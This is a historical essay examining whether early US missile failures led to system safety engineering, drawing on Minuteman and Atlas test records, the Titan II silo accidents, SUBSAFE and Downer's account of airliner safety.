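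Engineers also had to find out whether a large solid-fuel missile could take off from inside a silo. The Air Force Test Center's *September 15, 1959* describes how, on that date, they fired a full-size Minuteman with dummy upper stages and only a few seconds' fuel at a test station on Leuhman Ridge in California. A nylon and steel cable controlled where the missile came down. By May 1960 they had run eight of these tests and learned enough about the silo's design, including how to deflect the flames, to cancel the remaining ten. An enthusiasts' page, *Minuteman I Test*, also gives Boeing's planned total as 18.

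These tests were trial and error too, since the engineers chose a silo design by firing missiles out of it. But they didn't have to wait for a complete missile, and a failure would have destroyed only one partly filled motor and done some damage to a test silo. They also tested one question at a time, which made the results easier to interpret.

The results were so good that the Air Force skipped the usual component flights. The first Minuteman flew on 1 February 1961 with every stage and subsystem live. No earlier American missile had begun its flights with such an all-up test, according to the *Cape Canaveral Minuteman Chronology 1959-1970* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), a companion to Stumpf's history of the missile. The Minuteman flew 4,600 miles and came down in the target area. Time's *Closing the Gap* called the flight a "bold gamble" that would take months off the test program.

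The Atlas planners had rejected an all-up first flight because it would come late and a failure would be hard to trace. Minuteman's solid-fuel motors had none of the valves and plumbing of a liquid-fuel engine, so there were fewer parts to check after a failure, and its engineers had years of experience with earlier missiles. Even so, the all-up test tried more unproven equipment at once than any early Atlas flight. If fly-fix-fly means launching a machine to see what goes wrong, Minuteman's first flight fits the term better than Atlas's.

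On the next flight, on 19 May, the missile veered off course after the second stage ignited, and a safety officer destroyed it. A third missile flew successfully on 27 July, and the engineers moved on to launches from a silo. The first missile launched this way exploded on 30 August, and radio data indicated that the second stage had ignited too soon. The silo had only minor damage, and the engineers concluded that launching from silos was still sound. A successful launch from the same silo that November supported their diagnosis.

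The University of Arkansas Press counts 13 successes in 16 tests by 29 June 1962. The results apparently got worse after that. Time's *The Lesson*, written soon after the United States canceled its Skybolt missile in December 1962, gives a total of 18 successes, four partial successes and six failures. If both counts used the same standard, only five of the next 12 tests were full successes. Time reported that three of the last five tests had failed at least partly, including one in which the missile exploded just after launch.

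Concurrency applied to Minuteman too, so the Strategic Air Command received its first Minutemen during this period. The Air Force had approved production of the first 150 missiles in March 1960, eleven months before the first flight. Flight tests of that version ended on 20 February 1963, ten weeks after the first missiles entered service. Engineers kept changing the design, and in May they flew a Minuteman with small rockets that pushed the spent third stage away from the warhead.

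Claim 5 is therefore wrong about development testing. The Air Force and its contractors moved some of their trial and error to the ground and prepared better for the rest, but they kept launching missiles, losing some, and correcting the faults. In the same years, other engineers on the program used fault trees to study unwanted launches. The two methods were compatible, as the Fletcher Committee had recognized in 1961.

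The record of Minuteman II, the next version, fits the standard account better. The missile met every test objective on its first flight in September 1964 and, according to the University of Arkansas Press, had an unbroken run of successful launches through July 1966. By then the Air Force required formal safety programs, which may have helped. But Boeing and the Air Force had launched more than 50 Minutemen from the Cape before the new version flew, and the flight record doesn't show how much of its success came from the safety program and how much from experience.

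### How the programs' leaders described their method in 1964

In May 1964, *Air Force* magazine published a special issue for the missile program's tenth anniversary. The issue appeared before the safety textbooks, when many of the people who had run the program were still in their jobs or had recently left.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) gives management most of the credit for the program's success. It opens with Schriever's statement that "management is the pacing factor" in acquiring weapons. In its account, the technology had been promising for years, but committees and slow decisions delayed the missiles. It attributes the success of Schriever's division to quick answers from the top and engineers who could settle disputes between contractors.

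Butz, the magazine's technical editor, called the program "a classic example of orderly engineering" that had needed very little new science. Donovan and Doll told him that quality control mattered more for missiles than for aircraft, because missiles had smaller safety margins and no pilots or backup systems. They admitted that losing five Atlases in a row had been one of the most trying periods, but they thought the overall record was good. They pointed out that a new aircraft often made hundreds of development flights before it entered service.

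The phrase "fly-fix-fly" does not appear in Butz's article, the article on management, or Schwiebert's chapters on management and testing. Neither does "system safety", although the missile division had had a safety office for almost four years.

Butz also dates systems engineering, the practice of designing a missile and its ground equipment together, to the missile program. Ramo-Wooldridge was doing this work before the first Atlas flew, though Butz thought only Titan and Minuteman fully represented the idea. Leveson therefore has the order wrong, at least for these missiles, when she writes in her NASA article that missile losses led to systems engineering.

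The issue discusses the failures openly. Schwiebert tells how Schriever, after a discouraging run of them, gave each program director a small figurine with a miserable face, to be returned only after a successful flight. The directors returned the figurines one by one, each figurine wearing a tiny halo. The issue's plainest statement about method is a caption under a photograph of a failed missile test: "The missilemen learned from failures, but the failures were expensive and heartrending". The magazine's editors, not Schwiebert, wrote the captions.

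These accounts were also publicity. Schwiebert (1964) explains in *USAF's Ballistic Missiles* that he was the Air Force Systems Command's historian and that its information office supported his work. He wanted to show the public what it had received for some $17 billion. He could read classified files and interview the people involved, so he probably knew about the embarrassing events he left out. He writes that Atlas D tests began in April 1959 and that the missile made a full-range flight by July, but he doesn't mention the three explosions in between. He also says that Minuteman went forward "almost without problems". An Air Force information officer had gone further in the magazine's January 1962 article, calling the May 1961 Minuteman flight "generally successful" although it ended when a safety officer blew up the missile.

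The articles do not mention system safety, but this is weak evidence that it had no influence, because an anniversary issue was more likely to praise generals and famous scientists than a small safety office. The Air Force was also facing public criticism of its missiles' reliability and had recently lost three Atlas Fs in their silos, so its supporters had good reason to write about order and progress. But if the leaders believed that the losses had discredited their way of working, they did not say so in these articles. They presented the losses as a necessary part of a method that had succeeded.

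Schwiebert describes one silo accident in detail. In December 1960, at Vandenberg Air Force Base, a hydraulic valve in an elevator failed, and a Titan I dropped into its silo five times faster than it should have. Its tanks broke open and it exploded, damaging the silo beyond economical repair. Schwiebert saw this as an example of how "an otherwise insignificant component" could ruin an entire undertaking. Twenty years later, the Space Division's handbook blamed what was probably the same accident on the elevator's designers. Both explanations could be right, since the valve may well have failed because of the designers' oversight.

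## How historians explain the change in engineering methods

The people who ran the missile program said in 1964 that it had succeeded through good management. Stephen Johnson, an aerospace engineer who became a historian, reached a similar conclusion from Air Force archives, but he puts much more emphasis on the missiles' failures, which he believes forced the Air Force to control engineering changes more tightly. His account supports the general idea behind the standard one, but the details differ because he writes mostly about missiles that failed in tests and officials who wanted reliable weapons at a predictable cost.

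Johnson calls the result systems management, a combination of systems engineering, project offices with their own budgets, and formal rules for changing a design. *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson 2002) follows its development from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s. In the foreword, Air Force Historian Richard Hallion explains that the system satisfied four groups by giving officers new weapons quickly, scientists novelty, engineers dependability, and managers predictable costs. He doesn't list safety, although it overlaps with dependability. The Air Force published the book, and Johnson hoped it would dispel the belief that systems management stifles research, so he too was arguing for a position. But his position was different from the safety engineers', and he supported it with memoranda and reports that they did not cite.

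### When systems engineering began

In her NASA article, Leveson writes that investigators traced the early missile losses to design, operations and management, and that systems engineering and system safety "were developed" as a result. This cannot be true of systems engineering, which began earlier.

In 1949 an Air Force advisory group under Louis Ridenour recommended giving systems engineering a much stronger role. The Air Force's laboratories were standardizing components across many aircraft to save money, and the group thought this gave component specialists too much control over each aircraft as a whole. This concern, rather than exploding missiles, prompted the recommendation. In December 1952 General Donald Putt issued procedures that called for "integrated systems engineering" and made one contractor responsible for designing a complete weapon. At about the same time, the Martin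 Company, which later built the Titan, began putting a single manager in charge of all work on each product.

Ramo-Wooldridge, which directed the technical work on the Atlas, formed a missile division in 1954. By April 1955 the division had a systems engineering department. Its engineers checked the contractors' work and looked for improvements that no single contractor would have found. Their study of the nose cone led to an Atlas half as heavy. They also found that the Martin Company had chosen a poor flight path for the Titan, and a better one added 600 miles to its range.

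In October 1956, eight months before the first Atlas flight, the Air Force and Ramo-Wooldridge agreed on a legal definition of systems engineering. The first task in the definition was to solve problems at the interfaces between subsystems, where Leveson says faults went unnoticed.

| Date | Systems engineering and control of changes | Missile losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Ridenour group's recommendation | |
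| December 1952 | Putt's procedures | |
| April 1955 | Systems engineering department at Ramo-Wooldridge | |
| October 1956 | Legal definition of systems engineering | |
| 1957 | | First three Thor launch attempts and first two Atlas flights |
| April to June 1959 | | First three Atlas Ds |
| Fall 1959 | Configuration control on Minuteman | |
| March 1960 | | Atlas at Vandenberg |
| September 1960 | First Atlas flight under configuration control | |
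| December 1960 | | Titan I at Vandenberg |
| 1962 | Missile division's first general rules for configuration control | |
| June 1963 to May 1964 | | Four Atlas Fs in their silos |

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, also treats systems engineering as part of the Atlas project from its early years. In *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998), he presents it as a way for the Air Force to coordinate many companies working on untried technology, a need that existed before there were any explosions.

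A weaker version of Leveson's statement is defensible. A systems engineering department can exist and still miss things, and Ramo-Wooldridge's influence on the Atlas was limited by what already existed. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out in 1964 that the missile's engines had almost reached their final form under earlier programs. Johnson (2013) himself sounds rather like Leveson in *Success, Failure, and NASA Culture*, a short article in the next issue of the same NASA magazine. He writes that the many failures of early rockets and satellites led engineers to develop processes for preventing more of them. His book shows that he means processes added to systems engineering, which existed before the failures.

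### What the failures changed

Hallion blames cost overruns and some of the failed missile flights on the loss of checks the Air Force had used for aircraft. Officers had always inspected an aircraft at each stage, from drawings to prototype to production, and pilots and mechanics then reported its faults to engineers. Schriever's division avoided much of this bureaucracy to save time, and a missile had no pilot to report faults.

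Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers knew that flights alone could not replace the checks. They calculated that a missile with a 50 percent chance of working in wartime needed a 90 percent success rate under ideal test conditions. Each subsystem could therefore fail in only 2 or 3 percent of flights. To be 95 percent confident that a subsystem's failure rate was below 2.5 percent, they would have needed about 120 flights in a row without that subsystem failing. They instead tested single subsystems on the ground and used flights to find problems in how the subsystems worked together.

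The missiles kept failing anyway. The first eight Atlas flights included five failures, and the Atlas D succeeded only 68 percent of the time. Johnson gives the causes of 13 Atlas D failures:

- random failures of parts: five
- mistakes by personnel: four
- engine problems: two
- design flaws: two

On these figures, better analysis of the design would have prevented only a few of the losses. But the categories may understate the value of such analysis, because a missile that one random failure can destroy could reasonably be said to have a design flaw as well.

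Engineers also discovered that some missiles had failed because they did not match their drawings. In the rush to correct faults, contractors, launch crews or the Air Force had changed the hardware without recording the changes. The remedy was configuration control, which keeps a design, its paperwork and the machine in agreement. Suppose an engineer wants to raise the voltage of a power supply from 5 volts to 7. Everything that draws power from it may have to change as well. The engineer submits the change to a board on which every affected group has a member, the groups work out the consequences, and the board approves or rejects it. If the board approves, the drawings, hardware and test procedures are updated together.

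The Air Force took configuration control from Boeing, which had used it on aircraft and brought it to Minuteman. Minuteman, the first Air Force missile program to adopt it, had not yet flown a missile and was learning from other programs' failures as well as from Boeing's experience. The Atlas program adopted it in 1960. Configuration control is the clearest case in Johnson's book of failures forcing a change in method, but the change is rather different from the one in the safety texts, because a change board makes fly-fix-fly work better. It ensures that each fix reaches every drawing and machine it should and does not cause a new fault elsewhere.

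### What officials concluded in 1960 and 1961

Two explosions at Vandenberg Air Force Base, an Atlas in March 1960 and a Titan I in December, destroyed test facilities and made the problem harder to hide. The Air Force had told Congress that its missiles were nearly 80 percent reliable. Colonel Ray Soper, one of Schriever's deputies, put the true figure at 56 percent. In October 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which wanted more B-52 bombers, complained that in a year with the Atlas it had had "zero probability" of launching one and hitting a target.

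Several investigations followed. In November 1960 an Air Force board blamed poor training, too little testing, and weak control of configuration and quality, and it recommended more tests. A Pentagon study finished in May 1961 criticized the rushed test schedules, and a Senate subcommittee found them too optimistic. These investigators asked for more testing in response to the same sort of losses that are supposed to have discredited trial and error.

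In April 1960 Brigadier General Charles Terhune, who had been Schriever's technical director, made an argument close to the later case against fly-fix-fly. He observed that aircraft lose their faults gradually over many flights, because the crews want to stay alive. Nobody had that motive with a missile. "There is even a tendency to leave it alone so it won't blow up," he wrote. Years before the safety textbooks made the point, Terhune saw that aviation's way of learning from experience did not carry over to missiles. But he worried that the Air Force was not exercising its missiles enough to find their faults, and he wanted a better test program. His argument is some of the best evidence for the standard account of the problem, but it counts against the usual account of how it was solved.

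Johnson's claim that the Vandenberg explosions helped spur the development of Minuteman cannot be right, because the Air Force had awarded contracts for the missile's motors in 1958 and approved production in March 1960. He also writes that both explosions happened while crews were loading liquid propellants, but Schwiebert traced the Titan I explosion to a falling elevator. Johnson's account of Minuteman's origin is more convincing. In late 1957 Colonel Edward Hall persuaded Schriever to support a solid-fuel missile by arguing that loading liquid propellants was slow, expensive and dangerous. Danger was therefore one of the reasons for Minuteman from the beginning, along with the great military advantage of launching within seconds.

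### Money

Control over changes was first tightened because of problems with contracts and costs, not because of explosions. Ramo-Wooldridge could issue binding technical instructions to the contractors, but its staff often preferred to persuade them in meetings, and many changes never reached the contracts. When Air Force officials went to negotiate prices, they found that the companies were building things that did not match the official record, at a much higher cost than anyone had planned. In June 1956 a committee concluded that nearly everyone had cared more about working fast than about following regulations. In February 1957, before any Atlas had flown, new procedures required cost estimates for technical instructions.

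Configuration control later served the same purpose. Sometime between 1958 and 1960, somebody at Boeing, or perhaps Colonel Samuel Phillips, the director of the Minuteman program, realized that the change board could also control spending. If an engineer proposed a change without estimating its cost and effect on the schedule, the board would reject it. Managers could then predict what the project would cost, hold engineers to their estimates, and write contracts around an agreed design. Johnson thinks this contributed greatly to finishing Minuteman on time and on budget. He regards it as the main way managers gained control over development work, which they had sought since the start of the century.

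Phillips took the method to NASA when he became director of the Apollo program. ASK Magazine (2013), in a review of Johnson's other book, links this move to the program's rising costs. According to Lichtgarn in *The Secret of Apollo*, another review of that book, investigators of the 1967 Apollo fire found nothing wrong with the basic management system. Lederer's safety organization came after the fire. At NASA, then, managers under financial pressure brought in configuration control and the fire led to system safety, but the fire can easily be credited with both if they are treated as one reform.

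### Reliability is not the same as safety

The failures that interest Johnson also produced reliability engineering, a specialty closer to system safety. Johnson explains in *The Secret of Apollo* that rocket engines shook the whole vehicle at many frequencies, breaking joints and electronics. No single kind of engineer could solve this problem, and in the 1950s it gave rise to this specialty and a bigger role for quality assurance. Technicians shook parts on vibrating tables before accepting them, and manufacturing workers needed certificates to solder. Inspectors watched the work and reported problems through a separate channel, so contractors and officials could not easily pressure them.

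System safety engineers wanted similar independence, but their aim was to keep the machine from hurting anyone or destroying anything, while reliability engineers wanted it to do its job. Leveson's article gives the example of a stronger tank, which is more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but may do more damage if it does burst, because the pressure is higher. By her own distinction, most of Johnson's evidence is about reliability. It shows that failures changed how engineers worked, but not that failures created system safety.

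She does have support for calling system safety a branch of systems engineering. Air Force Systems Command's *AFSCM 375-5* (1966), a systems engineering management manual issued under Schriever's name, lists safety among specialties such as reliability, maintenance, transport and human performance. The manual credits these specialists with having "forced a recognition that a system does not consist of equipment alone". But it attributes the need for total system design to the growing complexity of weapons, says that the command drew its procedures from experience with major programs, and does not single out accidents.

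Trial and error also survived wherever engineers could not calculate the answer. Small disturbances in the flow of fuel could make an engine burn unevenly and explode. Johnson writes that mathematics was of little help, so engineers found safe engine shapes by experiment. Wernher von Braun's team set off small bombs in the exhaust of the Saturn rocket's engines to check that the engines could recover.

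### Did the new methods work?

Johnson says that systems engineering, backup systems and tests under spaceflight conditions together cut failure rates for robotic spacecraft from about 50 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. Engineers were adopting all three at about the same time, while also gaining experience, so the figures can't show how much any one of them contributed.

Two of Johnson's cases come a little closer to a comparison. In one, von Braun's team avoided systems engineering, yet its Saturn rockets were extremely reliable. Johnson explains that the team had stayed together for nearly four decades and had learned from 30 years of tests and failures, beginning in Germany in the 1930s. This is probably the strongest historical example for developing rockets by fly-fix-fly, but it also shows that the method can take decades and can depend heavily on keeping the same people.

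The European rocket Europa is a contrasting case. Several countries shared the work, and the organization in charge could neither award contracts nor direct the engineering. The British first stage had flown well, but every attempt to fly it with the other countries' stages failed. In July 1969, Europa had its fourth failure in a row. This is good evidence that someone has to manage the interfaces, but weaker evidence for any particular American method, because Europa's managers lacked the authority to make any method work.

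### What Neufeld and MacKenzie add

Neufeld (1990), in the Air Force's official history of its ballistic missiles, shows that the service made some of its most important safety improvements for reasons other than safety. In 1958 it was already considering a Titan that would use propellants it could store in the missile and launch from inside the silo without an elevator, and it formally proposed these changes in April 1959. The changes removed the liquid oxygen and the elevator, at least one of which figured in each of the four Atlas F silo explosions. The reasons Neufeld gives for launching from inside the silo are a faster response, less time exposed to attack, and no elevator to buy and maintain.

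He also dates the first official talk of retiring the Atlas under McNamara to March 1961, when the Defense Department included it in a list of 92 programs and issues sent to the services for comment. McNamara was soon telling a congressional committee that liquid-fuel missiles were costly and cumbersome. The Atlas had some 40,000 parts, many of them delicate, and crews had to fuel it with extreme care. Danger was therefore already an argument for retirement two years before the first Atlas F exploded in its silo, but it was raised together with cost and upkeep.

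In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie mainly explains why missiles became so accurate, which has little to do with explosions, but he also describes a long dispute over what test flights could prove. American crews fired their test missiles from California across the Pacific, whereas in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics doubted that accuracy on one path guaranteed accuracy on the other. Fixing the faults found in tests could not remove this doubt, so even a long run of successful tests left room for argument about how the missiles would behave in use.

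### Histories of safety science

The most thorough work by historians of safety is a series of reviews by Paul Swuste of Delft University of Technology and his colleagues, which covers the field from the late 19th century. In *Developments in the Safety Science Domain and in Safety Management*, Swuste, van Gulijk and colleagues (2015) write that actual and potential disasters led to two approaches after the Second World War. The growing chemical industry developed loss prevention, mainly to keep dangerous substances inside their pipes, and the aerospace and nuclear industries developed reliability engineering. The reviewers trace fault trees to "the military sector".

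This broadly agrees with the standard account, but it isn't an independent test of it. The reviews cover published books and articles in English and Dutch, not Air Force files or accident reports, so they can show when an idea reached print but not why an office in California adopted it. A later review, *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017), followed references from a long list of journals that included *Hazard Prevention*, the System Safety Society's own magazine. If the founders' version of events was wrong, this method could easily repeat it.

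The reviews are more useful as evidence about safety research outside the military. Swuste and colleagues write that a systems approach entered mainstream safety science between 1979 and 1988, about two decades after the Air Force opened its missile safety office. It reached the process industries first and then workplace safety. *Prevention, behaviour and the makeable man*, a chapter on the 1950s and 1960s in a history of the field, emphasizes ergonomics, damage to property, and a Dutch theory of how accidents arise from the way people carry out tasks. So Leveson may well be right that a researcher such as Hollnagel could have missed what the American military was doing.

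### The missing history of the phrase

Johnson explains the test failures and the rise of configuration control without using the terms "fly-fix-fly" or "system safety". No historian seems to have studied where "fly-fix-fly" came from, whether missile engineers used it for their own work, or when safety teachers first applied it to the Atlas. There also seems to be no archival history of the missile division's safety office. This second gap matters more, because the claim that missile losses led to system safety depends on why that office opened.

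Johnson does not connect the safety office with the Atlas explosion at Vandenberg in March 1960, though his chronology makes a link plausible. The explosion destroyed the missile and its test facilities four months before the office opened, and it could have persuaded someone in the division that missiles needed their own safety staff. In Johnson's account, the Air Force responded to its failures with more testing, better quality control and change boards.

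## Accidents and learning from failure after system safety was adopted

Claim 6 is that system safety prevented accidents that fly-fix-fly would have let happen. It doesn't depend on why the Air Force opened its first safety office, so it could be true even if the rest of the standard account were wrong. The safety texts support it with falling accident rates and stories of hazards that engineers caught in time. Neither shows how much of the improvement came from system safety. The best safety record Leveson reports is that of a submarine program the Navy started because a submarine sank, and airliners became extremely safe partly by learning from crashes.

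### Accident rates and prevented accidents

The Air Force's rate of serious aircraft accidents fell from more than 10 per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s to fewer than 2 by the late 1980s, according to a chart in the Air Force Safety Agency's handbook. Over the same period, the annual cost of the accidents rose from around $100 million to almost $1 billion because each aircraft had become so expensive. The agency uses these figures to argue for spending money on safety, but a reader could easily take the falling rate as proof that system safety worked.

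The chart begins in 1955, and the Air Force did not extend its safety specification to aircraft until September 1963, so any improvement before then had other causes. Over those decades the Air Force also bought newer aircraft and changed its training and maintenance. The agency attributes about two-thirds of accidents to operations and one-third to logistics, and only some of the logistics accidents to faulty design, which suggests that these changes mattered a great deal. If the shares were similar in the 1950s, preventing every logistics accident would have lowered a rate of 10 only to about 7. Designs that made pilots' mistakes less likely would have lowered it further, but probably not to 2.

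The agency's case histories are better evidence, because in two of them safety engineers identified a hazard before any aircraft crashed. One engineer, reviewing a change that let the B-52 bomber carry cruise missiles under its wings, noticed that if a missile's front attachments released and the rear ones did not, the missile would tear loose with part of its mounting and badly damage the wing. On the F-18 fighter, another safety engineer persuaded managers not to let a hot-air duct run hotter, because it could start a fire.

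The agency also makes an argument that doesn't depend on accident statistics. The contractor's safety program for the F-14 cost less than a third of the price of one aircraft, so it was worth the money if it had even a one-in-three chance of saving a single F-14 in ten years. That is a good reason to pay for such a program, but we can learn little from it about how many accidents the program prevented.

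Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, writes that false alarms and accidents involving nuclear weapons in the past 50 years never led to an unintended launch or nuclear explosion, mostly because engineers were so conservative. To prevent accidental detonation, they used simple mechanical devices and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Roughly, isolation meant keeping stray electricity away from the detonators, incompatibility meant requiring an arming signal that an accident was very unlikely to produce, and inoperability meant making essential parts stop working in a fire or crash.

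This explanation is plausible, but Leveson has no group of differently designed weapons to compare with these. There were also few severe tests. If ten bombs had been through violent crashes without a nuclear explosion, the true chance of an explosion in such a crash could still be as high as one in four, because at that rate ten crashes would pass without one about 6 percent of the time.

### The Titan II fire of 1965

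The Titan II stayed in service until 1987. Its deadliest accident came in 1965, three years after the Air Force published its first safety specification for missiles. Contractors were strengthening the silos against nuclear attack. At one near Searcy, Arkansas, they were welding blast doors, improving the hydraulic system and installing lights, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2015). The Air Force had removed the warhead but left the missile in place with all its propellants, and the 750-ton door at the top of the silo was closed.

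On 9 August, 55 workers were in the silo when it filled with heat and smoke and the lights went out. Most of the workers near Gary Lay, a 17-year-old on his first day there, rushed to an emergency ladder, but Lay ran through the flames to the passage to the control center. Hubert Saunders, who knew the layout from working at other silos, got out the same way. The other 53 died, all but one of them by suffocation. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Accident (1965)* calls the accident the largest loss of life at any American nuclear weapons facility.

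Investigators concluded that a welder had hit a hydraulic hose with a welding rod and set fire to the spray. A survivor quoted in ARGenWeb's *Silo Fire Casualty List* denied that anyone had been welding, and said a year of court proceedings had pointed to fluid spraying from a broken line onto a wire. Either way, the fire would have killed far fewer people if it had been easier to get out. The investigators noted the poor ventilation, the lack of other exits and an elevator with no independent power.

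With the power off, the air-conditioning stopped and the silo warmed to 80°F, ten degrees above the boiling point of the missile's oxidizer. The oxidizer could have caused an explosion, but the temperature fell first.

The investigators blamed human error, which was fair, since a worker had hit a hose with a welding rod. But somebody had also decided that 55 people could work in a closed silo around a fueled missile. An analyst could have asked beforehand what would happen to them in a fire, and the missing exits would have been obvious from the drawings. So the accident was a failure of operations and also of hazard analysis, if any was done.

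The Air Force's rules may not have required such an analysis. Builders began this silo in January 1961, fifteen months before the first missile safety specification. The specifications did not cover retrofitting until the revision of June 1966, ten months after the fire. The Searcy fire is at least as likely a reason for that addition as the Atlas F explosion in a newly modified silo, but this is a guess without the revision's drafting papers.

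System safety staff and workplace safety staff could also both fail to take responsibility for workers. The Air Force's Space Division later described a contractor that damaged satellites 26 times in two years while building them, including twice with a forklift and twice with a crane hook. The system safety staff had never looked at manufacturing because the workplace safety staff were supposed to cover it.

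After the fire, the Air Force suspended work on its Titan II silos when 21 of the 54 were finished, according to Associated Press reports in US Deadly Events' *1965 — Aug 9, Titan II ICBM silo fire leading to workmen suffocation*. The Searcy silo was back on alert by the end of September 1966. Its missile, serial number 62-0006, later went to a silo near Damascus, Arkansas.

### The Titan II explosion of 1980

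On the evening of 18 September 1980, a maintenance crew at Damascus forgot the required wrench. The crew took an unauthorized one that had been serving as a doorstop, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015). The wrench's socket came off, fell about 80 feet and punctured a fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the silo's crew, then the neighbors, and early the next morning sent in airmen to measure the fuel vapor.

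At about 3 a.m. missile 62-0006 exploded. The explosion threw the silo door 200 feet into the air, killed Senior Airman David Livingston and injured 21 other people. The warhead landed about 100 feet from the entrance gate, and its safety features worked, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*. Replacing the silo would have cost about $225 million, so the Air Force filled it in.

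Using the wrong wrench broke the rules, but people who work above a thin-walled fuel tank for almost two decades will eventually drop something, whichever wrench they use. In fault-tree terms, a falling socket could cause a fuel leak without any second condition. Leveson wrote in 2019 that most operator errors come from designs that make an error inevitable. An engineer could have found this hazard before an accident, and a net or a tether might have controlled it.

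By 1980 the military's safety standard had covered a weapon's whole life for eleven years, and it included an analysis of how people would operate and maintain the weapon. It is unclear whether the Air Force ever had this analysis done for the Titan II. The standard took effect through contracts, so it influenced new weapons much more than the Titan II, whose tanks and work platforms dated from around 1960.

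Afterwards, a congressional inquiry found the missile essentially reliable. It recommended better communication with local officials and a change in the policy of refusing to confirm whether nuclear weapons were present at an accident. Neither change would prevent a socket from piercing a tank. Aviation Week's *February 2, 1981* (1981) reported that a panel had found the Titan II safe, supportable and in good physical condition.

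The two accidents don't refute claim 6, because engineers designed the missile and its silos mostly before system safety became a requirement. But they count against the idea that the Air Force left fly-fix-fly behind in the 1960s, because it was still discovering serious hazards through accidents in the oldest missile still in service. The warhead, the part of the missile with the strictest Air Force safety rules, released no radioactive material in the explosion.

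### SUBSAFE

The strongest outcome figures in the safety texts come from the Navy, which created the SUBSAFE program after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. Before that, Leveson writes, the United States lost a submarine in peacetime about every two or three years. In the 57 years after, it lost no submarine in the program.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost between 19 and 28 submarines in 57 years, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the comparison is slightly uneven, because the old rate covers all submarines and the later figure covers only those in the SUBSAFE program, which did not include the *Scorpion*, lost in 1968. The Navy also switched from diesel to nuclear submarines over these decades, and later boats had better steel, welding and navigation. SUBSAFE probably deserves much of the credit, but these figures can't show how much.

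SUBSAFE is unusually narrow. It covers only the hazard that flooding might get out of control and the submarine might be unable to recover. The Navy uses ordinary system safety for other hazards, except those of the nuclear reactor, which has its own approach. SUBSAFE relies on certification, audits, training and careful records, and its managers reject arguments based on untestable probabilities. They investigate incidents, but Leveson calls this a very small part of their work.

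So the program with the best record started as a response to an accident. The Navy used the loss of the *Thresher* to identify a whole class of accidents and looked for every way one could begin, whereas the simplest form of fly-fix-fly would have corrected whatever sank the *Thresher* on every similar submarine. The Navy's approach supports claim 6, because most of what SUBSAFE prevents has presumably never happened. It also shows that an organization can learn a lot from a single accident if it is willing to draw a broad lesson.

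### How airliners became safe

Airliners are the hardest case for anyone who thinks analysis has to replace learning from accidents. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how experts judge dangerous technologies, gives accidents a central role in explaining why airliners are safe. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) starts from the puzzle that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, expects each critical system in a new airliner to run for more than a billion hours, on average, before it fails, yet testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years.

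Engineers therefore test the parts, add backups and multiply the failure probabilities, much as Boeing did for Minuteman. Multiplying is valid only if the parts fail independently, but one flock of birds can enter two engines, and an exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft.

The tests have a similar weakness, because a test is useful only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of what matters. To find out whether an engine can survive hitting birds, for example, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire and at what speed.

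Downer concludes that such tests and calculations cannot justify a figure like one failure in a billion hours. Yet airliners really are about that reliable, as they have proved over an enormous number of flights. He resolves the puzzle by arguing that the FAA does not really depend on its calculations. It knows how earlier airliners performed, checks that the new one differs from them only a little, and expects it to perform about as well. This works because of three things:

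- **Service experience.** Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, so even rare faults eventually appear.
- **Learning from failure.** Investigators study each crash in great detail, and engineers change later designs and tests to match. Airliners have had rounded windows since two Comet jets broke up in 1953 and 1954, because cracks had started at the corners of their square ones. Pressure tests had missed the problem.
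- **Stable designs.** Lessons from one aircraft apply to the next only if the two are very similar. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners.

Downer tests the argument on Concorde, which flew at more than twice the speed of an ordinary airliner and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in the crash near Paris in July 2000. Downer cites an estimate that implies a risk of about 1 in 10 million of dying on an ordinary flight. At that rate, the Concorde fleet would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal crash in its whole career. Concorde was very probably less safe than ordinary airliners, although a single crash cannot show by how much, or how far its new features were to blame.

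Leveson wrote her 2020 account of aviation in reply to Hollnagel, not Downer. She argues that airlines became safe by doing many things, "not simply investigating accidents". Engineers analyze each new design for failures, add backups, and make sure that damage to one part does not spread to others. But she calls the aircraft's design only "a small part" of the explanation and gives a good deal of credit to regulators, pilots' associations and programs for reporting near misses. Her 2003 description of careful fly-fix-fly was even closer to Downer's view.

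Leveson and Downer differ mainly on what came first. Leveson thinks investigators can study each crash thoroughly today because other measures have left so few. In Downer's account, decades of studying crashes made those other measures good enough. The Comet supports Downer, because its engineers had tested for the danger and their test was wrong. Leveson accepts that accidents corrected many such assumptions. She also wrote in 2003 that electronic controls and new cockpit displays had raised accident rates and led pilots to make different kinds of errors, which supports Downer's view that lessons lose value when designs change.

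Near-miss reports don't fit neatly into either fly-fix-fly or system safety. They let people learn from experience without anyone having to die. An industry with thousands of flights a day gets far more of these reports than a missile force does.

Downer's argument gives little support to developing missiles by waiting for accidents, because none of his three conditions held. Each missile flew only once, the Air Force had only 54 Titan II silos compared with the thousands of airliners in service, and the designs kept changing under concurrency. He considers nuclear reactors too few and too varied for the same kind of learning, and in his book *Rational Accidents* he extends his doubts to the systems behind nuclear deterrence. He and Leveson largely agree on this.

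But he is just as skeptical of the alternative. If tests and calculations cannot establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours for an airliner, they cannot do so for a missile either. The Fletcher Committee had distrusted Minuteman's figures for much the same reason. Engineers can use analysis to find hazards they may then be able to remove, but they cannot use it to prove that they have found every hazard.

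### Past accidents in the rules of system safety

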